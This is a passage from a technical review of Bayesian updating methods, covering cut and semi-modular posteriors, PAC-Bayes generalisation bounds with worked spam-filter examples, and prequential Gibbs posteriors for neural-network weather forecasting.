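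Pompe and Jacob point out that the errors in the two models can be correlated in studies of medical treatments or training schemes. Analysts often first model who received the treatment and then model the outcome for the same people, and an unrecorded characteristic may affect both treatment and outcome. To account for this, Pompe and Jacob give every observation a random weight, find the best-fitting φ and then the best-fitting θ using the same weights, and repeat this many times. The resulting intervals have the right coverage in large samples.

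Nicholls and colleagues reply that the interval for φ has correct coverage under the cut if the model for Z is right, and that φ is usually the parameter of interest. They add that semi-modular inference did no worse than the alternatives in their small-sample simulations, and that the method of random weights is not order-coherent. The first reply is sound for φ but does not address θ. In the HPV study, θ contains the slope that relates infection to cancer, which the epidemiologists wanted to know. For a user who cares about θ, correct coverage in large samples seems more important than getting the same answer from every division of the data.

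A related objection is that the parameters of a badly wrong model lose their physical meaning. Nicholls and colleagues again answer that the aim is to estimate φ, which keeps its meaning because the model for Z is sound.

### Later uses

Frazier and Nott use the extended theorem directly. They replace the likelihoods of suspect modules with other losses, such as ones less sensitive to outliers, and keep the log loss for the trusted data. In their derivation, they first update φ on the trusted data, then combine the result with the prior for θ to form a new prior, which they update on the suspect data. They cite order-coherence, as extended by Nicholls and colleagues, for the form of the second update. Each module can then have its own learning rate, and they suggest a rate of 1 for a module with a trusted probability model.

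Lee and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2022 paper, instead describe semi-modular inference as a sequential Gibbs posterior, in which the analyst first forms a Gibbs posterior for φ and then applies Bayes' theorem to θ given φ. For a full cut, the loss in the first step is −ln p(Z | φ), which does not depend on beliefs. The awkward p(Y | φ) remains as the normalising constant of the second distribution. This form lets them apply existing large-sample theorems. They also choose the amount of feedback by putting a prior on it and learning from held-out data. In a simulated time series, this predicted better than either the full cut or ordinary Bayes when the model was misspecified, and correctly favoured ordinary Bayes when the model was right.

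*Optimization-centric cutting feedback for semiparametric models* (2025) describes partial cuts as optimal when the misspecification is mild, citing work by Frazier and Nott among others. Kock and colleagues apply the idea to models with more than two modules. Their example relates stock-market volatility to the yields on two grades of bonds, and the distribution assumed for any of these variables may be wrong. With d distributions, choosing a full cut or no cut for each would mean comparing 2^d combinations, so they give every distribution its own influence parameter and search over continuous values. They also stress that a learning rate in generalised Bayes generally affects only the posterior's spread in large samples, while an influence parameter also moves its centre. In the biased-data example, changing the influence parameter moved the average estimate of φ from 0.55 to 0.30 and then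 to 0.

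## PAC-Bayes bounds: what the sum of losses does there

An order-coherent update can still lead to poor predictions. PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bounds are guarantees about predictions on new data, and the simplest one also leads to the Gibbs posterior, by a different argument. The bounds use a prior, but it doesn't have to represent anyone's beliefs.

Suppose a company is choosing a spam filter. Each value of θ is a filter, and its loss on an email is 1 if it misclassifies the email and 0 otherwise. The company has n labelled emails, drawn independently from the same source as its future mail. Let r(θ) be the filter's average loss on these emails and R(θ) its expected loss on a new one. Before looking at the emails, the company fixes a prior π over the filters. Afterwards it picks a distribution ν over them in any way it likes, and classifies each new email with a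 filter drawn from ν. It knows E_ν[r], the average of r under ν, and wants an upper bound on E_ν[R].

### Deriving the bound

*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) proves a bound that goes back to a preprint by Olivier Catoni. The bound holds for any loss between 0 and 1 and any positive λ chosen in advance.

1. Take one filter θ. Because r(θ) is an average, exp(λ(R(θ) − r(θ))) is a product with one factor for each email, exp((λ/n)(R(θ) − l_i(θ))), where l_i(θ) is the loss on email i. The emails are independent, so the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values. Hoeffding's inequality limits each of these to exp(λ²/(8n²)), and the whole product to exp(λ²/(8n)).
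2. Average over the prior. The prior does not depend on the emails, so we can average over filters and over samples in either order. The expected value over samples of E_π[exp(λ(R − r))] is therefore also at most exp(λ²/(8n)).
3. Replace the prior by an arbitrary ν. By the variational formula behind the Gibbs posterior, λE_ν[R − r] − KL(ν‖π) is at most ln E_π[exp(λ(R − r))], whatever ν is.
4. Apply Markov's inequality, which says that a non-negative quantity with an expected value of at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ.

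With probability at least 1 − δ, the following then holds for every ν at once:

E_ν[R] ≤ E_ν[r] + λ/(8n) + (KL(ν‖π) + ln(1/δ))/λ.

For losses between 0 and C, the second term becomes λC²/(8n).

Step 1 uses both the sum of losses and independence. Suppose n = 1,000, KL(ν‖π) = 5 and δ = 0.05, so KL + ln(1/δ) is about 8.0. The last two terms of the bound are smallest at λ = √(8n × 8.0), or about 253, where they add up to 0.063. If the chosen filters misclassify 10% of the sample on average, the company can be 95% confident that they will misclassify at most 16.3% of new mail. But if the 1,000 emails were all copies of one email, the expected value in step 1 could be as large as about exp(λ²/8), and the smallest possible gap would be 2.0, which is useless because the loss can't exceed 1.

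Picking one filter out of 148 with equal prior weights gives a KL of ln 148, or about 5. Alquier gives an example with 100 classifiers, the best of which has an error rate of 0.26 on 1,000 observations, and obtains an upper bound of 0.322 on its true error rate. He contrasts this with a small neural network that has 1,000,100 weights, each −1 or 1, and is trained on 10,000 images. The formula then gives about 5.9 (the tutorial prints 13.58), and either number is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. A useful bound for a large network therefore needs a prior that favours good weights.

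### The price of choosing λ

The best λ depends on KL(ν‖π), which the company doesn't know until it has chosen ν. It can't try several values and keep the best result, because the 95% guarantee applies to one value fixed in advance. According to *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (2021), some published results make this mistake when they optimise the parameter.

The usual remedy is to fix a finite list of k values and replace ln(1/δ) with ln(k/δ), which makes the bound hold for all k values at once. With the integers from 1 to 1,000, the gap in the example rises from 0.063 to 0.086. With the seven powers of e between 1 and 1,000, it rises only to 0.075, even though the nearest powers to 253 are 148 and 403.

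*Learning inexact alternating minimization for convex problems with quadratic coupling* (2026) uses such a list for an algorithm whose steps are learned. The loss on each training problem is a discounted sum of the errors at successive steps. These errors may depend on each other, because the proof treats their sum as one bounded loss and requires independence only between training problems. The analyst must fix the discount factor, the number of steps and the variance of the prior before training.

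Other bounds have no λ. Seeger's bound, in a form improved by Maurer, says that the KL divergence between two coins whose chances of heads are E_ν[r] and E_ν[R] is at most (KL(ν‖π) + ln(2√n/δ))/n. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) counts it among the tightest for bounded losses. With the same KL, n and δ, it limits the error rate to 0.012 if the filters make no mistakes on the sample, while the Catoni-type bound gives 0.063. If they make mistakes on 26% of the sample, it gives 0.332, slightly worse than the 0.323 from the best λ.

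### Does the loss have to be a sum?

Steps 2 to 4 do not use the sum of losses. *Generalization of Hamiltonian algorithms* (2024) states a version of the bound for any function F of the predictor and the whole sample, and allows the prior to depend on the sample. The bound on E_ν[F] then contains the logarithm of the expected value of exp(F), which must still be bounded. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) explains that the usual assumptions of a fixed prior, a bounded loss and independent data serve only to control this term.

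A PAC-Bayes bound is easiest to prove when the loss is a sum of independent terms, but it can also be proved for some other losses. For example, the squared distance between θ and the observed frequency of rain is not an additive loss. But if 1,000 days are independent, changing the weather on one of them shifts the frequency by 0.001 and the loss by at most 0.002. McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's to functions like this and gives step 1 with C = 2. With KL = 5, the loss expected on a fresh sample of 1,000 days then exceeds the observed loss by at most 0.126. So this loss has a PAC-Bayes bound, although updating on it in stages generally gives a different posterior from updating all at once.

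Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, describe a more general result by Kuzborskij and Szepesvári. It bounds the gap between any function of independent observations and its expected value, using how much the function changes when a fresh observation replaces one of the old ones. The proof reveals the observations one at a time and records how each changes the function's expected value. These changes add up to the gap, so the proof has a sum to work with even when the loss is not a sum over observations.

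The loss in the exponent of the posterior can also differ from the loss in the guarantee. *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures* (2024) builds posteriors from an arbitrary function of the predictor and the sample, and bounds the ordinary expected loss.

### One formula with two justifications

For a fixed λ, the ν that minimises the Catoni-type bound is the Gibbs posterior, proportional to π(θ) exp(−λr(θ)). Since r is the total loss divided by n, the learning rate on the total loss is η = λ/n. Winter, Melikechi and Dunson (2023), in *Sequential Gibbs Posteriors with Applications to Principal Component Analysis*, present this justification alongside the coherence argument of Bissiri and colleagues. In PAC-Bayes, the prior is an arbitrary reference distribution, and the aim is a small upper bound on the expected loss. *PAC-Bayesian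 Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning* (2026), on rules for choosing treatments, also obtains a Gibbs posterior by optimising a bound and contrasts this with deriving it from axioms.

In generalised Bayes, additivity ensures that updating in stages gives the same result as updating once, whereas in PAC-Bayes it limits how far the sample average can differ from its expected value. The PAC-Bayes use doesn't require the learning rate to stay the same as data arrive, and the rate that gives the tightest bound falls as the sample grows. With KL = 5 and δ = 0.05, the best λ is 179 for 500 emails and 253 for 1,000, so the best weight per email falls from 0.358 to 0.253.

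A weight that falls with the sample size breaks order-coherence, as the rate 1/√n did for generalised Bayes. Suppose one filter makes 10 fewer mistakes than another in each half of the sample. A single update on all 1,000 emails, with weight 0.253, multiplies the odds in favour of the better filter by exp(0.253 × 20), or about 157. Two successive updates on 500 emails each, with the best weight for that sample size, 0.358, multiply them by exp(0.358 × 20), or about 1,280.

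The company could keep the weight at 0.253 forever. Staged updates would then agree, but the term λ/(8n) would stay at 0.032 however much data the company collected. With a million emails, the gap would be 0.032 instead of the 0.002 that the best λ allows. How much a fixed weight loosens the guarantee depends on the bound. A second bound by Catoni, which Alquier also presents, drops the term λ/(8n) and transforms the rest instead. At a fixed weight of 0.253 and with unlimited data, it limits the error rate to 0 for filters that make no mistakes on the sample, and to 0.285 for filters that are wrong on 26% of it. With this bound, the permanent gap disappears only when the sample error is zero or one.

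The falling weight need not make predictions worse. Frazier (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations of Post Bayes Belief Updates*, presents a result that a Gibbs posterior's predictions converge to those of the best parameter value even if the weight per observation shrinks to zero. One of the conditions is that the weight falls more slowly than (ln n)/n. The weight from the Catoni-type bound is proportional to 1/√n, so it meets this condition. Frazier concludes that the learning rate matters more for statements about the parameters than for predictions, especially in large samples.

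Neither justification makes the posterior's uncertainty about θ correct. Winter and colleagues estimated a mean and a variance with a single Gibbs posterior, and tuned its learning rate η until the 95% intervals for the variance contained the true value 95% of the time. The intervals for the mean contained the true mean 60% of the time for normal data, and never for data from a Gumbel distribution, which is skewed. When they gave each parameter its own learning rate, the intervals for both parameters contained the true values 95% of the time.

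### Data that depend on the past

Spammers change their methods in response to filters, so successive emails may not be independent. Haddouche and Guedj (2022), in *Online PAC-Bayes Learning*, prove a bound for a stream of m observations with any joint distribution. Their proof uses expectations conditional on the past instead of assuming independence.

Let μ_i be the expected loss on observation i given the earlier observations, and let λ now be a weight per observation. If losses lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the factor exp(λ(μ_i − l_i) − λ²/8) has an expected value of at most 1 given the earlier observations. Multiplying the running product of these factors by the next one therefore never raises its expected value, which makes the product a supermartingale. The observations can be dependent because the bound on each factor is conditional on the earlier observations.

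In Haddouche and Guedj's theorem, the analyst has a prior π_i for each step, which may depend on all the earlier data, and a posterior ν_i. With probability at least 1 − δ, for losses between 0 and 1,

Σ E_{ν_i}[μ_i] ≤ Σ E_{ν_i}[l_i] + (1/λ) Σ KL(ν_i‖π_i) + λm/2 + ln(1/δ)/λ.

The guarantee is about a sum of expected losses, one per step, because dependent data may have no single expected loss that applies at every step.

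The theorem suggests an algorithm that uses the previous step's posterior as the current prior and reweights it by exp(−λ × current loss). With a fixed λ, this update is order-coherent, and Haddouche and Guedj present its agreement with the Gibbs posterior computed from the whole batch as a check on their method.

Their "test bound" is calculated by scoring each distribution on the next observation. The posterior at step i then equals the prior, so every KL term is zero. The λ in the bound no longer has to match the λ in the update, so an analyst can keep the learning rate fixed, which makes the updates coherent, and use a different λ to calculate the bound. With 1,000 observations and δ = 0.05, the average expected loss exceeds the average observed loss by at most 0.077. A later theorem by Chugg and colleagues has 1/8 where this one has 1/2, which lowers the limit to 0.039 for the same forecasts.

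The test bound uses only the losses of distributions that the analyst announced before each outcome, and it holds for every joint distribution of the data, so it satisfies both the weak and the strong prequential principles. The batch bound fails the strong principle because it assumes independence. However, the test bound covers the series of distributions as a whole, not the last one in particular. If the emails are independent and identically distributed, the company gets a guarantee for a filter drawn from a distribution picked at random from the 1,000 in the series, including the early ones, which were based on almost no data.

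### A bound that holds at every sample size

The Catoni-type bound holds only for a sample size fixed in advance. If the company checks it every evening and stops collecting emails when the result looks good, the 95% guarantee no longer applies. Chugg and colleagues solve this problem with the tools of the betting game.

For a fixed λ, the running product for each θ behaves like the capital of a bettor who starts with £1 and plays a game that is fair or unfavourable. The prior divides the initial £1 among these bettors, so their combined capital is also a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches £(1/δ) is at most δ. Using this in place of Markov's inequality in step 4 gives a bound that holds for every ν and every number of observations t at once:

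average expected loss ≤ average observed loss + λ/8 + (KL(ν‖π) + ln(1/δ))/(λt).

With λ = 0.253, the gap at t = 1,000 is 0.063, exactly as before. The company can now look at any time without loosening the bound at that sample size. At other sizes the bound is looser than it could be, as Chugg and colleagues point out. They also derive a bound that averages over λ, using a normal distribution centred on zero. The table shows the gaps for KL = 5 and δ = 0.05, with a standard deviation of 1/4 for the normal distribution.

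| Observations | Best λ for this size, valid at this size only | λ = 0.253, valid at all times | Average over λ, valid at all times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.200 | 0.348 | 0.264 |
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.071 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.035 | 0.023 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.032 | 0.008 |

(The formula in the paper's version of December 2023 leaves out a factor of 2 on KL and ln(1/δ). The last column restores it. Without it, the bound can fail for very small δ, even with a single predictor and fair coin tosses.)

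The theorem also lets the loss function change from step to step, provided it depends only on earlier data. Chugg and colleagues warn that there is "no free lunch", because for badly behaved data or losses the bound can be true but uninformative. The company may learn that its filters did well against the past year's spam but get no guarantee about a new kind of spam.

Seeger's bound needs a different argument, which runs backwards in time and requires the data to be independent or at least exchangeable. Making the bound valid at all times loosens it by a constant factor and a term that grows like ln ln t.

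### Using a posterior as the next prior

In these time-uniform bounds, the prior stays fixed while the posterior changes. A Bayesian would rather use each posterior as the next prior. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* explains that this has a drawback in an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound, because the sample size in the bound includes only the data used to form the latest posterior, and the bound does not depend on how much data went into the prior.

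Suppose the company trains a prior on 500 of its 1,000 emails and computes the bound on the other 500. The better prior reduces the KL, but the sample is half as large. In the example with KL = 5, the bound gets tighter only if the KL falls below 1.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, avoid this loss by splitting the quantity they want to bound. If π is the distribution from the first stage and ν the one from the second, then

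E_ν[R] = (E_ν[R] − γE_π[R]) + γE_π[R],

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen before the second stage. The last term is the expected loss of π, which is itself a posterior relative to the original prior π_0. The analyst can therefore bound it with all the data, including the emails that π never saw. The part in brackets is the excess loss of ν over a scaled-down loss of π. The two distributions tend to make mistakes on the same emails, so this difference varies less than the loss itself and is easier to estimate. With more stages, the analyst repeats the split for π.

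The excess loss on one email has four possible values: −γ, 0, 1 − γ and 1. The usual bounds for losses between 0 and 1 can't take advantage of its small variance. Wu and colleagues write the excess loss as a constant plus a weighted sum of three yes-or-no variables, and apply Seeger's bound to each variable.

The experiments used randomised neural networks trained on 60,000 images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and 60,000 images of clothing (Fashion MNIST). The stages grew in size. With eight stages, the first used 469 images and the last used 30,000. γ was 1/2 throughout. The table gives average error rates and bounds over five runs.

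| Method | Digits: test error | Digits: bound | Clothing: test error | Clothing: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior fixed before the data | 0.335 | 0.457 | 0.384 | 0.464 |
| Prior trained on half the data | 0.371 | 0.408 | 0.413 | 0.440 |
| The same, with excess loss over one reference network | 0.151 | 0.192 | 0.285 | 0.342 |
| Recursive, two stages | 0.139 | 0.321 | 0.266 | 0.404 |
| Recursive, eight stages | 0.097 | 0.158 | 0.192 | 0.242 |

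With two stages, the recursive method predicts better than the older ones, but its bound is worse than the excess-loss method's. With eight stages, both its predictions and its bound are better.

On the digits, the bound after the first of the eight stages is 0.612. Each later stage halves the previous bound and adds its own bound on the excess loss. The second stage gives 0.114 + 0.612/2 = 0.42, and the eighth gives 0.074 + 0.166/2, or about 0.16. The loose first bound contributes less than 0.005 to the final one. The KL divergence between successive distributions shrinks from about 1,850 at the second stage to about 18 at the eighth.

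This is the reverse of order-coherence. A Bayesian with independent data must reach the same posterior in eight stages as in one, so dividing the data has no statistical benefit. In Recursive PAC-Bayes, the number of stages changes both the posterior and the guarantee, and more stages worked better in these experiments. The final bound is still a sum, whose terms compare each distribution with the one before it. But these terms involve the expected losses of whole distributions, so they don't form a prequentially additive loss on parameter values.

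Ordinary neural networks misclassify about 1% of the digits or fewer, so getting a guarantee here means accepting a much higher error rate of 10%. Wu and colleagues also chose the split, and leave open how the method performs when someone else decides when the data arrive. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) states the recursion for a general loss, with any valid bound at each stage, and applies it to reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards.

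### Losses that depend on current beliefs

The ordinary average loss in a PAC-Bayes bound, multiplied by n, is additive and therefore trivially prequentially additive in the sense of Nicholls and colleagues. The bound does not use this fact.

A loss that depends on beliefs, such as the cut loss, breaks step 1 of the original proof. The loss on the tenth observation depends on what the analyst believed after the first nine, and therefore on those nine observations, so the factors in the product are no longer independent even if the observations are.

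The supermartingale argument can handle belief-dependent losses. The theorem of Chugg and colleagues allows any bounded loss function that the analyst could have written down before the observation arrived. Beliefs after nine observations are known before the tenth, so a bounded loss that depends on them qualifies. This is an inference from the theorem's conditions; Chugg and colleagues do not apply it this way. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) discusses similar bounds for sums whose terms may depend on the whole past as well as on the parameter value. These bounds use a measure of variance instead of a fixed range, and by the same inference they would cover belief-dependent losses too.

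If the loss is prequentially additive, the order-coherent Gibbs posterior also minimises the bound with the matching λ, but the guarantee can be weak. In the previous section's example with two values each of φ and θ, every probability lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so the cut losses for a 0 and a 1 can differ by up to 2 ln 4 ≈ 2.77. The cut posterior has a learning rate of 1, so the matching λ is 1. The first term of the gap is then 2.77²/8 ≈ 0.96 per observation, which is about as large as the losses themselves, and more data will not reduce it.

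The bound holds for every distribution, so the analyst can keep the cut posterior and calculate its guarantee with a smaller λ. For 1,000 observations and a KL divergence of 5, this reduces the gap to 0.175, although the cut posterior no longer minimises this version of the bound. Losses based on normal distributions, as in Nicholls and colleagues' example of biased data, have no upper limit, so the bound applies to them only under further conditions.

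A belief-dependent loss also changes what the bound guarantees. For an ordinary loss and independent data, the left side of the bound is the expected loss on a new observation, whereas for a belief-dependent loss it is an average of expected losses calculated from the beliefs the analyst held as the data arrived. If the loss is prequentially additive, reordering the data doesn't change the total observed loss, but it changes the intermediate beliefs and therefore the quantity that the bound limits.

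## A weather model updated by its own forecast errors

Forecasting centres correct their weather models as new observations arrive, a process known as data assimilation. Some recent models are neural networks that use the weather of the past few days and some random numbers to produce one possible state of the atmosphere for the next day. Different random numbers give a different state. A user can draw as many states as they like, but nobody can calculate the probability that the network gives to a particular state. Bayes' theorem can't be applied without that probability, which serves as the likelihood.

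Sinha Roy, Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Prequential posteriors*, put a scoring rule in place of the likelihood. Let θ stand for the parameters of the network, and let Q_t^θ be its forecast distribution for day t, given the earlier data. If the outcome is y_t, the loss of θ on that day is S(Q_t^θ, y_t), and the prequential posterior is

π(θ | y_1, …, y_T) ∝ π(θ) exp(−η Σ_t S(Q_t^θ, y_t)).

This is a Gibbs posterior whose loss is the prequential score of a network with fixed parameters. The same four authors had already used the idea for simulators in *Generalized Bayesian deep reinforcement learning* (2024). *Probabilistic Forecasting with Generative Networks via Scoring Rule Minimization* (Pacchiardi, Dueben and colleagues, 2021) trained networks by minimising the same kind of prequential score, which gives a single estimate of θ rather than a posterior.

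The total loss satisfies the weak prequential principle, because it uses only the forecasts for the past that actually occurred.

### Scoring a forecast from samples

The scoring rule must work with random draws alone. Sinha Roy and colleagues use the energy score, which for a single number such as a temperature is

S(Q, y) = 2 E|X − y| − E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast Q. For a weather map, the distances are between whole maps, treated as long lists of numbers.

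Suppose three draws for tomorrow's temperature are 18, 20 and 23 °C, and the outcome is 21 °C. The draws are on average 2 degrees from the outcome and 3.33 degrees from each other. The estimated score is twice the first average minus the second, or 4 − 3.33 = 0.67. If all three draws had been 20 °C, the score would have been 2. Without the second term, a forecaster would do best to put every draw at the median. The second term rewards spread, which makes the score strictly proper.

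The energy score has the units of the outcome, so switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the posterior unless η changes too, as with the median temperature. Sinha Roy and colleagues set η = 1 in their theory because rescaling the loss has the same effect as changing η.

### Losses that depend on past data

The loss on day t depends on θ and on earlier observations, as in the rain model, where θ is the chance that a day repeats the previous day's weather. Suppose θ is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal prior weights. The loss is the log score, with η = 1. The first day has probability 1/2 under both values of θ, so it leaves the weights unchanged.

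| Order of the days | Total loss, θ = 0.2 | Total loss, θ = 0.8 | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, rain, dry, dry | 3.44 | 2.06 | 4 to 1 for θ = 0.8 |
| Rain, dry, rain, dry | 0.67 | 4.83 | 64 to 1 for θ = 0.2 |

Both rows contain two rainy days and two dry ones, but reordering the days reverses the conclusion. The conclusion should depend on the order, which is the only evidence about whether weather persists. An ordinary Bayesian analysis of the same model gives the same odds.

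Updating in stages gives the same result as a single update if the analyst takes the days in order. In the first row, the odds for θ = 0.8 are 4 to 1 after two days, 1 to 1 after the third, and 4 to 1 again after the fourth. But the analyst has to remember the second day's weather as well as the current odds, because the third day's loss depends on that weather. Leaving out that loss would give final odds of 16 to 1.

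Unlike the cut loss, these terms do not depend on current beliefs about θ, so two analysts with different priors calculate the same losses. The losses add up over any division of the series into successive blocks, but they are not prequentially additive in the full sense of Nicholls and colleagues, because that definition allows the data to come in any order.

If the network forecasts each day from only a fixed number of earlier days, the analyst can recover ordinary additivity by storing each day together with those earlier days. The total loss is then a sum over these records, which the analyst can process in any order as long as each one stays intact.

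### Which parameters should the posterior favour?

No neural network is an exact model of the atmosphere, so there is no true θ for the posterior to find. Sinha Roy and colleagues take their target from a report that Skouras and Dawid wrote in 2000, and explain it with an example from that report:

Y_t = X_0 + X_t,

where X_0, X_1, X_2 and so on are independent draws from N(0, 1). One can think of Y_t as the error of a thermometer on day t. X_0 is a fixed error from the factory, and X_t is a fresh error each day. A forecaster predicts the same number θ every day and pays the squared error.

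The θ with the lowest total loss is the average of the observed errors, which converges to X_0, the best forecast for this particular thermometer. If X_0 = 1.5, forecasting 1.5 gives an average daily loss of 1, while forecasting 0 gives 3.25. Before anyone has used the thermometer, however, the expected loss is 2 + θ², which is lowest at θ = 0. An estimate that converges to 1.5 is wrong by that standard, because 0 is the best forecast for a thermometer picked at random from the factory.

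Skouras and Dawid therefore use the conditional one-step-ahead risk, which is the expected loss on day t given everything observed before it:

ℓ*_t(θ) = E[ℓ_t(θ) | y_1, …, y_{t−1}].

The target is the θ that minimizes the sum of these risks over the days so far. Sinha Roy and colleagues give the daily risk as (X_0 − θ)² + 1, which treats X_0 as known. A forecaster who sees only the errors Y_t has to estimate X_0, and the risk is then (m_t − θ)² + 1 + 1/t, where m_t is the sum of the earlier errors divided by t. The target still converges to X_0 because m_t does.

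Dawid and Tewari (2020), in *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes*, credit Skouras and Dawid with showing that an estimate from a wrong model may have a random limit, because the best model can depend on the data that occurred. They ask when a method can achieve conditional risk nearly as low as that of the best rule in some class, whatever process generates the data. For yes-or-no predictions, they prove that such a method exists exactly when one exists in the worst-case setting, which makes no probability assumptions about the data.

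A method can learn rules such as "predict rain if the air pressure is below θ" from independent data, but not in the worst-case setting. No method can therefore guarantee good performance, measured by conditional risk, uniformly over all processes. The theorem of Sinha Roy and colleagues applies to one process at a time and requires assumptions about that process.

### The concentration theorem

The running total of the differences between each day's loss and its conditional risk is a martingale, so an argument like Dawid's proof of calibration shows that the average loss approaches the average risk. Skouras and Dawid extended this to all values of θ at once. Write L_T(θ) for the total loss, L*_T(θ) for the total conditional risk, and A_T for a normalising number, which is usually just T. The main assumptions are:

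- The possible values of θ form a closed and bounded set, and the losses do not grow too fast. One sufficient condition is that Σ_t E[sup_θ ℓ_t(θ)² | past]/A_t² is finite.
- Neighbouring values of θ have similar losses.
- L*_T(θ)/A_T converges, uniformly in θ, to a limit with a single, clearly separated minimum at θ*.
- The prior density is continuous and positive at θ*.
- L_T(θ)/A_T is smooth near θ*, where its matrix of second derivatives converges to a positive definite matrix H, and it stays clearly above its minimum elsewhere.

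Let θ̂_T be the value of θ with the lowest total loss. By the theorem, when η = 1, with probability one θ̂_T converges to θ*, the posterior probability of any neighbourhood of θ* approaches 1, and the posterior distribution of √A_T (θ − θ̂_T) approaches N(0, H⁻¹).

Pacchiardi and colleagues had proved a similar result for θ̂_T, but assumed that distant observations become nearly independent and that the series eventually settles into a stable pattern. The thermometer violates the first condition, since any two of its errors have a correlation of 1/2, however far apart. The newer theorem assumes instead that the average conditional risk converges. Its proof works on one series at a time, so the limit can differ between series, as it does between thermometers.

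The theorem does not guarantee that the posterior's intervals are reliable. With a flat prior, squared error and η = 1, the posterior for the thermometer has variance 1/(2T), but the estimate varies around X_0 with variance 1/T. A nominal 95% interval therefore contains X_0 only 83% of the time, however large T is. Setting η = 1/2 would correct this, but the theorem holds for either value.

A more basic difficulty is that neural networks will usually fail the requirement of a single minimum. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, changes θ but leaves every forecast the same. The units in a layer of 16 can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways, all of which give the same forecasts. The forecasts may still converge to the best available ones, but the theorem does not cover that case. Sinha Roy and colleagues verify the conditions on the losses and the risk only for a simple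 autoregressive model, in which each value is a weighted sum of earlier ones plus noise, and leave deep networks to future work.

### Updating 150 networks

Sinha Roy and colleagues represent the posterior by 150 versions of the network, each with its own parameters. This method is called sequential Monte Carlo, and the versions are its particles. The data arrive in blocks called episodes. For each episode, the algorithm does the following:

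1. It weights each particle by exp(−loss on the new data). If a few particles would take most of the weight, it first applies only a fraction of the loss, chosen to keep the effective number of particles at 75.
2. It draws 15 particles at random according to the weights.
3. From each of the 15, it takes ten random steps guided by the slope of the total loss, and keeps the result of every step, which gives 150 particles again.
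4. It repeats these steps until it has applied the whole loss.

Most such algorithms keep only the last step of each chain, so this version is called "waste-free". The third step uses the loss on the whole series, so the algorithm needs the old data, although in theory the current posterior and the last few days of weather are enough for the next update.

The particles only approximate the posterior. The algorithm estimates each energy score from a finite number of draws, and an unbiased estimate of the loss does not give an unbiased estimate of exp(−loss). The algorithm also omits the usual check that accepts or rejects each random step. Sinha Roy and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly speaking, the theorem's guarantees do not apply to the results.

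They tested the missing check on an autoregressive series in which each value depends on the previous five. For step sizes between 0.001 and 0.1, the particles matched the posterior better without the check, because it rejected most of the large steps. With step sizes below 0.00001, the particles hardly moved with or without the check. The experiments on larger models used a step size of 0.000001. Different models need different step sizes, so the particles weren't necessarily stuck in those experiments. Still, it is hard to know how well 150 particles represent a posterior over thousands of parameters.

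### Three experiments

The autoregressive series was also the simplest test of forecasting. After an initial training set, the data arrived in batches of ten, and forecasts of 300 unseen values improved as more batches arrived. Using more than 150 particles, or chains of more than ten steps, helped little.

The second experiment used Lorenz 96, a chaotic set of equations that behaves like a very simplified atmosphere. It has slow and fast variables, and the network received only the eight slow ones. The network had 4,442 parameters and forecast each state from the previous ten. Each episode contained 100 observations.

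The rival was an ensemble Kalman filter, a standard method that runs many copies of a model and moves them towards each new observation. Its model left out the fast variables and replaced their effects with random noise. Sinha Roy and colleagues compared the two on three measures:

- The calibration error compares the stated probability of forecast intervals with how often they contain the outcome.
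- The normalised error is the root mean squared error divided by the range of the data.
- R² is the share of the variance that the forecasts explain.

The network forecast worse than the filter at first, but eventually overtook it because the filter's performance hardly changed as data accumulated. On a separate test series of 2,000 observations, the network's two error measures fell towards 0 and R² rose towards 1. Sinha Roy and colleagues present these results as curves, without a table of values.

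The comparison favours the network in the long run, because the filter kept the same wrong model throughout while the network could learn. It shows that learning a model from data can beat keeping a bad one, but not that a posterior forecasts better than a single well-trained network. Pacchiardi and colleagues had already obtained good forecasts of Lorenz 96 from single networks:

| Training method | Calibration error | Normalised error | R² |
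|---|---|---|---|
| Minimising the energy score | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.993 |
| Minimising the kernel score | 0.220 | 0.016 | 0.994 |
| Ordinary regression, no probabilities | – | 0.020 | 0.991 |
| Adversarial network (GAN) | 0.370 | 0.076 | 0.859 |
| Improved adversarial network (WGAN-GP) | 0.165 | 0.079 | 0.850 |

An adversarial network learns by competing against a second network that evaluates its output. The table gives the version of each method that best balanced accuracy and calibration. The kernel score, another proper scoring rule, also needs only random draws. It gave slightly more accurate forecasts than the energy score, but its calibration error was about ten times as large, so the choice of proper score can matter a great deal in practice.

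The third experiment used real weather data from WeatherBench, a public atmospheric dataset. The network used the previous three days of data to forecast the next day's 500 hPa geopotential, a standard measure of large-scale pressure patterns, on an 8 by 16 grid over Europe. Each episode lasted about a year, with training data from 1979 to 1998 and test data from 1999 to 2002. Calibration and accuracy improved steadily from one episode to the next. The experiment included no rival method, so it shows that the updates work but not how they compare with other ways of training the network.

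Pacchiardi and colleagues tried a harder task on the same collection, forecasting the whole globe three days ahead from a single day of data. Training with the energy score gave a calibration error of 0.086 and an R² of 0.497. Adding energy scores for small patches of the map improved these to 0.055 and 0.522. Ordinary regression, which gives no probabilities, was slightly more accurate, with an R² of 0.530. These figures are not comparable with those from the European experiment.

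### An earlier version for economic forecasts

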